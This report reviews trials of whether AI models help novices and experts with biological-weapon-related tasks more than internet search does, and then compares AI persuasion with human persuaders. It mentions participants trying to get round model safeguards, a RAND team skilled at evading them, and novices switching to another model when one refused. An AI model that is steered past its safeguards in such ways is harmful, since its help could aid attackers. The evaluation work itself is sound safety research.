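One widely used expert baseline comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it so that an internet search wouldn't turn up the answers, and many questions depend on know-how that scientists rarely write down. Each question lists several statements, sometimes with an image. In the hardest version, test-takers must pick every true statement and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22%, even on questions in their own specialities.

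In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later scored 57%, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the document Anthropic published with the model.

A high score shows that a model knows things a novice doesn't. But the novice still has to ask the right question, describe the problem accurately and notice when the answer is wrong. The test doesn't measure any of these skills, or what the novice could have found by searching. SecureBio chose questions that searching wouldn't answer, so a search engine is bound to do badly on them, much as fuzzers do badly on flaws that have survived years of fuzzing. Somebody planning an attack would also face many problems whose answers are online, and AI would add less on those.

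Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, consider this test more informative than other public biology benchmarks. Even so, they think that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but that one that does well may or may not add much.

### Two trials with early models

The first two trials to compare AI with internet search used models from 2023, and neither found a clear benefit. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two others also had a language model. Each person could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

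Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for either biological or practical feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which limits how much a strong score can offset a very weak one. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to work.

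The trial was weak evidence that AI made no difference. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so AI could have helped somewhat without the trial detecting it. The models also had their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web.

OpenAI's trial was larger and partly removed the problem of refusals. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without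 knowing which group they came from.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The biologists gained more than the students, but that might be because the biologists' model answered everything. OpenAI noticed that the students spent a good deal of time trying to get around their model's safeguards.

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, but that conclusion depends on the threshold. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a "significant" result by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each result would have to pass a threshold of 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it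 had been the only thing measured.

The correction guards against picking out the best result afterwards, since OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups. But it also makes a small trial even less likely to detect a real danger. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test of the kind OpenAI used has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. Correcting for ten comparisons would raise the gain needed for the same chance of detection to about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. OpenAI pointed out that missing a real risk could do far more harm than a false alarm. It could have avoided the problem by naming total accuracy as its main measure before the trial began. Since it apparently didn't, the result is best read as a hint that GPT-4 helped.

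OpenAI also did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. It counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant. But OpenAI chose 8 as its threshold for concern by judgment, and nobody had shown that a plan scoring 8 was much more dangerous than one scoring 7.

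### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic set numerical warning levels. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

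The control group scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, though every participant's plan contained critical mistakes. Dividing by the control score gives ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to be reassuring and released the model with stricter safeguards.

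Ho and Berg noticed that no model could reach the upper line if scores stop at 100%, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it is out of reach too, since it would require a score of 105%.

The ratio also depends heavily on the scores of a handful of people in the control group. Anthropic gave the control score as 25% ± 13% without explaining the margin. Even if the margin only describes how much individuals varied, the average for a group of nine is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The table shows what Opus 4's score of 63% would have meant with different control scores.

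| Score with internet only | Ratio for Opus 4 | Compared with Anthropic's lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.2 | Between the two |
| 25% (the actual result) | 2.5 | Below the lower line |
| 35% | 1.8 | Well below the lower line |

Opus 4 would have crossed the lower threshold if the control group had scored below 22.5%. The same model could therefore have looked considerably more dangerous with a few careless or unmotivated people in the control group, or safer with a few good researchers in it.

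Anthropic presents its results as an update to RAND's, and models had improved by 2025. But only the RAND teams had to deal with refusals, so some of the change in results comes from the removal of safeguards. Few other developers published comparable trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic's later trials recruited people with more training. For Mythos Preview, it tested biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In a trial on virology protocols, average scores ranged from 27% in the control group to 68% in the condition with an agentic form of the model, according to *Section 2*. The ratio was again 2.5, although the tasks and people were different. In a second trial, on planning a catastrophe, no plan was both much improved by the model and credible enough to carry out,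 according to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same summary.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training. Anthropic now asks whether they can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The review urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people. Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

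### The 2026 novice study

The broadest comparison of AI with internet search is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for a study covering eight sets of biology questions and tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a data company, or at SecureBio, which created several of the tests.

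Ten of the novices had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written questions over two months, using only the internet for some tasks and AI for others. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the coding tasks and a virology exercise, and most did just one task, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the virology exercise. People with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

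After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, where odds are successes divided by failures. Their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

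| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Long virology exercise | 58% | 53% | Not tested |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored more than five times as high as novices without it, but only about 1.25 times as high as experts, so the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

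The comparison with experts favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not consult colleagues.

The comparison with internet search has a different weakness, which is that the control group's 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test may be hardly better than guessing. The multiple-choice questions listed between four and ten statements. Somebody guessing at random would get a question with four statements completely right about 6% of the time, and one with five about 3%. There is little doubt that AI helped, but the ratio is large partly because the questions were written to be hard to answer with a search engine.

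The long virology exercise supports the same conclusion. It was the only one of the eight tests in which people with several leading AI models did no better than the control group, and the only one in which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the work of finding the right source, which may be a large part of what AI usually contributes. The result is uncertain because only about 15 people took part and the researchers accidentally left a section out of the instructions.

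AI working alone often did better than novices using it. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. The gains in the table therefore probably understate what a novice could get by copying the model's answers. The novices beat the best model by 28% to 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. However, some participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

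Refusals seem to have made little difference to the novices. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI mentioned no difficulty getting past safeguards in their written answers and notes, though they may not have got every answer they asked for. These figures are shaky, because the language model that sorted the notes into categories also recorded AI refusals for 22% of people in the internet-only condition, who had no access to AI. A better reason to think that safeguards had little effect is that people could switch to another model when one refused. When the researchers tested four models alone on the long virology exercise, two refused most or all of the requests, but a novice could have turned to the other two.

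### What "internet only" means

All four of these trials gave the control group internet access, but the conditions were very different.

| Trial | Time allowed | What the control group could use |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Websites in English, but no dark web or printed material |
| OpenAI | Five hours for five tasks | Websites, databases and articles |
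| Anthropic, with Opus 4 | Up to two days | "Basic internet resources" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Ordinary search and other sources |

A short time limit usually favours AI, because reading papers is slower than asking a chatbot. The limit doesn't seem to have mattered much in OpenAI's trial, where only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. In the novice study, scores with AI rose on most tests as people kept working, while scores with internet only barely changed, so more time alone would probably not have let the internet-only group catch up. But the people who answered the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, and they could stop after half an hour without progress, when someone determined to find an answer might have kept going.

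Skill at searching can matter more than AI. RAND added an extra team whose members were good at getting round AI safeguards but had no background in biology. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, and Mouton and colleagues attribute the biological part of that success to diligent reading of published research rather than to the AI. The plan did not go through the final round of scoring, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even allowing for that, it scored about a point higher than the plan from the internet-only team with the same scenario. A control group that reads papers badly will make AI look more useful than it would be to an attacker who reads them well. OpenAI taught its participants how to get good answers from a language model, but does not mention training them to search the scientific literature.

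Access to paid journals matters for the same reason. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether its control group could read paywalled articles. If a model helps mainly by summarising a paper that the control group couldn't open, that is real uplift for an attacker without a subscription. But a student with a university library account could probably read the paper without the model, so for them the measured uplift is mostly an effect of the trial's rules. OpenAI's participants found detailed information about dangerous pathogens more easily than the company had expected, so a well-run search is a stronger baseline than many people assume.

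To keep AI out of the control group, Zhang and colleagues told people to use a version of Google's results page without AI summaries. OpenAI took stricter precautions with its biologists, who worked in a secure building without their phones while a supervisor watched their screens.

Rules like these make a clean comparison, but they prevent participants from getting help from other people. Outside a trial, a novice who is stuck can post a question on a forum or ask someone who works in a laboratory. Replies can take days, so of the four trials only RAND's seven-week exercise left much time for them, and its participants already had two teammates to ask, usually including one with experience in biology. If people in the other control groups could have asked a scientist, their scores might have been much higher and the measured uplift smaller.

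Whether a control group should be allowed to ask scientists for help depends on the task. A question about why a routine experiment failed sounds innocent, and many scientists would answer it, so a trial that forbids asking them exaggerates how much AI adds. But a request for help with a weapon could lead the scientist to call the police, so few attackers would risk it. Part of AI's value to attackers may be that they can ask it for help without telling anyone, especially if the model runs on their own computer.

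## Does AI help in a real laboratory more than the internet does?

The trials in the previous section graded what people wrote. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or noticing that cells look unhealthy. In the only large laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it used models from mid-2025.

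### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Random assignment put 76 in the internet arm and 77 in the AI arm.

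The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the way scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were low-risk. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a test of measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

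Both arms could use search engines, videos and scientific papers. They could read forums but not post on them, and they could not email or message anyone. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet arm, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of its 76 members later reported occasional use of AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The AI arm could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to an arm.

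The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### Statistical power

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. Hong and colleagues expected, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each arm, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

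The table compares those planning assumptions with the trial's results. The actual rates for individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

| Core task | Expected, internet | Expected, AI | Actual, internet | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
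| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers' assumption about cell culture without AI was nearly exact, but the other two tasks proved far harder than they had assumed. The gain from AI was largest in cell culture and smallest in cloning, the opposite of what they had expected.

Only nine people in the whole trial completed all three core tasks, so two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%. Using the internet arm's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. That figure is probably too high, because they analysed the results with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts but is stricter than the test in their original plan. With Fisher's test, the chance is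 about 24%. An 80% chance of detecting the same rise would take more than 300 people in each arm.

The confidence interval includes everything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it to about 17%, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

The trial does rule out a very large effect. In a survey taken before the results came out, the median forecaster predicted that 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed only about once in a million trials. So the trial is strong evidence that AI helped these novices less than forecasters expected, but it provides little evidence on whether AI helped them at all.

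### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
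|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between the other two groups'. Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, although with only 17 virologists the ranking may be partly luck. The virologists badly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, perhaps because it is hard to remember being a beginner. They did better on uplift. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial's results fit 1.3 better than 2 but can't exclude either.

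Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial could provide little evidence about moderate effects and tested only one group of people with one generation of models.

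### Signs of a modest benefit

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet arm (p = 0.059). The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. Neither comparison is conclusive, because leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives, and the researchers tested four tasks separately. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as p = 0.059 about one time in five.

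Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI arm for every step except the last step of cloning. This count overstates the evidence because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. The same people worked through the steps, and anyone who failed an early one could not reach the later ones. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

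The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which let the results on each task inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing that few people had succeeded.

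Gains of that size on each task could compound over a long procedure. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. But in the same model, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Most people in both arms did not get past cloning, where AI did not raise the completion rate.

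Participants in both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and those with AI rated it above any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading how to do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Some participants in the AI arm may have used the models poorly. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although a model could have looked at a photograph of their cells or equipment. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Struggling participants may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use.

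### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial had a more favourable result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. None had experience of this kind of work, and the job took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

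| Completed the task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| On the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, luck would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have narrowed the gap. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than the measured gap. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

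Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this should focus on describing how AI helps, because people vary too much for significance tests to be worthwhile. That is reasonable with ten participants, but a description of how people used AI cannot show how well they would have done without it. They also recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to make a difference. The Active Site trial shows the risk of this advice, since a task can be so hard that AI users fail too.

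To help with this problem, they also recommend dividing a procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt each segment, including people who failed the one before. At Active Site, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce virus. The rates of 18% and 12% for virus production therefore partly reflect the AI arm's success at the earlier task. Among those who had passed cell culture, about 26% of the AI arm and 21% of the internet arm went on to produce virus. If everyone had received healthy cells, the trial could have measured AI's effect on virus production separately.

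### Novices or experts

Critics of the Active Site trial object that it studied the wrong people. A trained biologist can ask a model better questions and recognise a wrong answer, so trained people should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices can make a virus with AI, people with some training may have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attackers have often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior government biodefence researcher.

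The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has about 300 million people but only around 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million in each group wanted to commit mass murder, there would be 300 would-be attackers among the novices and 0.2 among the experts. The danger AI adds depends on the number of would-be attackers multiplied by the increase in their chance of success. On these figures, raising the experts' chance by 30 percentage points would add only as much danger as raising the novices' chance by 0.02 points, and no trial could detect a gain that small.

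This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, and that all 300 novices could find a laboratory, money and several free months. The group that gains most may be people between novices and experts, such as those with a first degree in biology, who are numerous and need less help than novices. The Active Site participants don't represent this group well, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques.

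Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift among experts. One difficulty is that experts differ from each other much more than novices do. A small trial could easily put the best experts in the same arm, and the result would then reflect their ability more than the effect of AI.

A crossover design would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with the internet and another of similar difficulty with AI. Half start with AI and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

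The savings can be large. Suppose N experts take part, their scores have a variance of σ², and the correlation between one person's two scores is ρ. Then the variance of the estimated effect is:

- 4σ² ÷ N with two separate groups
- 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ N with a crossover

If ρ is 0.6, the variance of the estimate from a crossover trial is a fifth of that from an ordinary trial, so a crossover trial with 20 experts would be as precise as an ordinary trial with 100. The trial would have to measure something like the time taken or the quality of the product. If it measured only success or failure, people who succeeded at both tasks or failed at both would reveal little about the difference.

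In a crossover, people who learn a technique from AI in the first task will still know it in the second, when they are supposed to be working without AI, which would hide some of the benefit. The two tasks also have to be equally hard, or at least appear equally often in both conditions. Each expert has to give twice as much time, a serious demand when a task takes weeks. With about 100 experts, ordinary random assignment would probably balance the arms well enough, but few studies could recruit so many.

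Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR who helped to run the Active Site trial, expects expert trials to be feasible but substantially harder than the novice trial. Recruitment is a problem, and success is difficult to define when the work is new, whereas the novices were following established methods. Research with dangerous applications also needs closer supervision. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti still recommends piloting expert trials now, since the designs will take several attempts to get right.

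The choice of baseline would matter even more in an expert trial, because scientists who are stuck normally ask a colleague. A realistic trial would let both arms do this and use any other resources experts normally use, but give AI to only one arm.

### What the trial says about current models

No published laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have tested 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the Active Site result for laboratory work and contrasts it with much larger gains on computer-based tasks.

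In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which ten novices used a new model, Beam, and ten used an older one, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The report acknowledges that the trial did not capture hands-on skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, because nobody did any laboratory work. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. At most, it could show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, and ten people per group is hardly enough for that.

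According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute reports less reassuring results from its internal studies: novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and models were much more helpful than experts with PhDs at troubleshooting experiments. Without a control group, the first finding can't show uplift, because more than half of the novices in Active Site's study grew human cells without AI.

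The old trial's records give the best clue to how newer models would perform. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the cloning task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any practical work. These choices require no hands-on skill, so a model can help with them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to show that practical skill was the obstacle.

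But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The researchers checked the participants' notebooks to work out what people had actually used in their last attempt.

| AI arm, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

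Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people who asked for materials had received and followed good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI arm's success rate in cloning would have been about 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly were presumably also better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that better models could give the AI arm a clear advantage in cloning, where AI had its worst result in the trial.

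*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since many novices learned cell culture from websites and videos. But more than half of the people with a workable cloning plan still failed. A real attacker would also have to find a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which the trial supplied, and carry out the whole procedure, which the trial never asked anyone to do.

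After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of participants in the AI arm would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. Those predictions look low if newer models no longer give the bad cloning advice.

Participants in the AI arm used models that companies have since replaced several times, so their result sets no upper limit on what current models can do. The internet arm's result should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and planners of a new trial can now start from a measured success rate of 6.6%. They would still need a new control arm, because the participants and the internet will have changed. If the success rate in that arm were again about 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of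 detecting a gain of 15 percentage points but would probably miss a gain of five.

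## Which human persuaders should AI be measured against?

Many kinds of people try to change others' minds, from strangers arguing online to professional fundraisers, and AI can be measured against any of them. In the largest comparison so far, AI moved opinions further than every group of people tested, but its lead over ordinary volunteers was twice its lead over coached debating champions. In a smaller study that gave everyone the same list of arguments, AI had no clear lead.

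### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants usually rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, have a conversation about it, and then rate it again. The change alone doesn't measure persuasion, because people often give a slightly different answer the second time. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to a persuader or to an active control, which is a similar but neutral activity such as a chat on a non-political subject. If the average rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to a persuader and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. These are points on the scale, not a share of people converted, so an effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

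What the control group does can affect the measured effect of persuasion. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot built on GPT-4o argued for a moderate position on American aid to Ukraine. The control group talked to a chatbot that was called "neutral" but instructed to leave people with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The study therefore measured the difference between persuading people and reassuring them, which could be larger than the effect of persuasion alone. It probably wasn't much larger here, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group hardly changed.

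An easier method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Much of the research on AI persuasion has relied on such perceptions, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). In *This House Debates AI*, for example, a Llama model won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, but raters chose the winners, so the result does not show that anyone's opinion changed.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. However, *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such correlations cannot show that the better-rated of two messages is more effective. For instance, people who already support a policy may find every message in favour of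 it convincing, so their ratings and attitudes would both be high even if none of the messages had changed their minds.

Studies of chatbots support this. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect how much they gave to charity. In a second experiment by Walter, people enjoyed talking to a chatbot more than talking to a person or reading a text, and felt it addressed their concerns better, but it changed their opinions no more than the person or the text did.

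### From volunteers to debating champions

Early comparisons found little difference between AI and people. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* pooled 121 experiments and found that AI communicators of many kinds were, overall, about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered only seven studies of language models and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference, but results varied greatly between settings.

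Many of the humans compared with AI were weak persuaders. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that earlier studies of political persuasion used messages by non-experts from crowdsourcing sites, and that such messages can be poor. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), they compared GPT-4's messages with messages by persuasion experts. GPT-4 rivalled the experts and beat them on some issues.

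*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions. Participants talked with either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and were not told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

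The human persuaders ranged from random volunteers to world-championship debaters. Some of the volunteers had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Many of them returned for a second experiment, in which they used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see the responses it would have given at key moments.

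| Persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | About 5.7, by subtraction |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was about 13 points, so it was 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople but only about 1.4 times as persuasive as coached debaters. Coaching probably helped more than the table shows. In their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

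A more thorough search for talented individuals might not have found anyone as persuasive as the AI. Persuaders within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above average would therefore score about 9.7, well short of the AI.

### Professional canvassers

The canvassers came from a British fundraising company, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare, but they persuaded people less than the debaters did and about as much as the laypeople from the tournament. Their experience was presumably with spoken rather than typed conversations. So a professional isn't automatically the strongest baseline, and an evaluation that used only canvassers would have made AI look better than one that used debaters.

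Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the canvassers a task closer to their job. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence, which the paper describes as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is a safer figure than the ratio, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio varies widely over that range.

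This experiment measured what people did with money, which is better evidence than a rating. But the money was a bonus they had just received, and the sums were tiny. The same company raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 each. Canvassers who are good at securing gifts of that size may have no special skill at persuading someone to give another ten pence. The AI also had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had been effective in an earlier experiment.

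### Should AI have to slow down?

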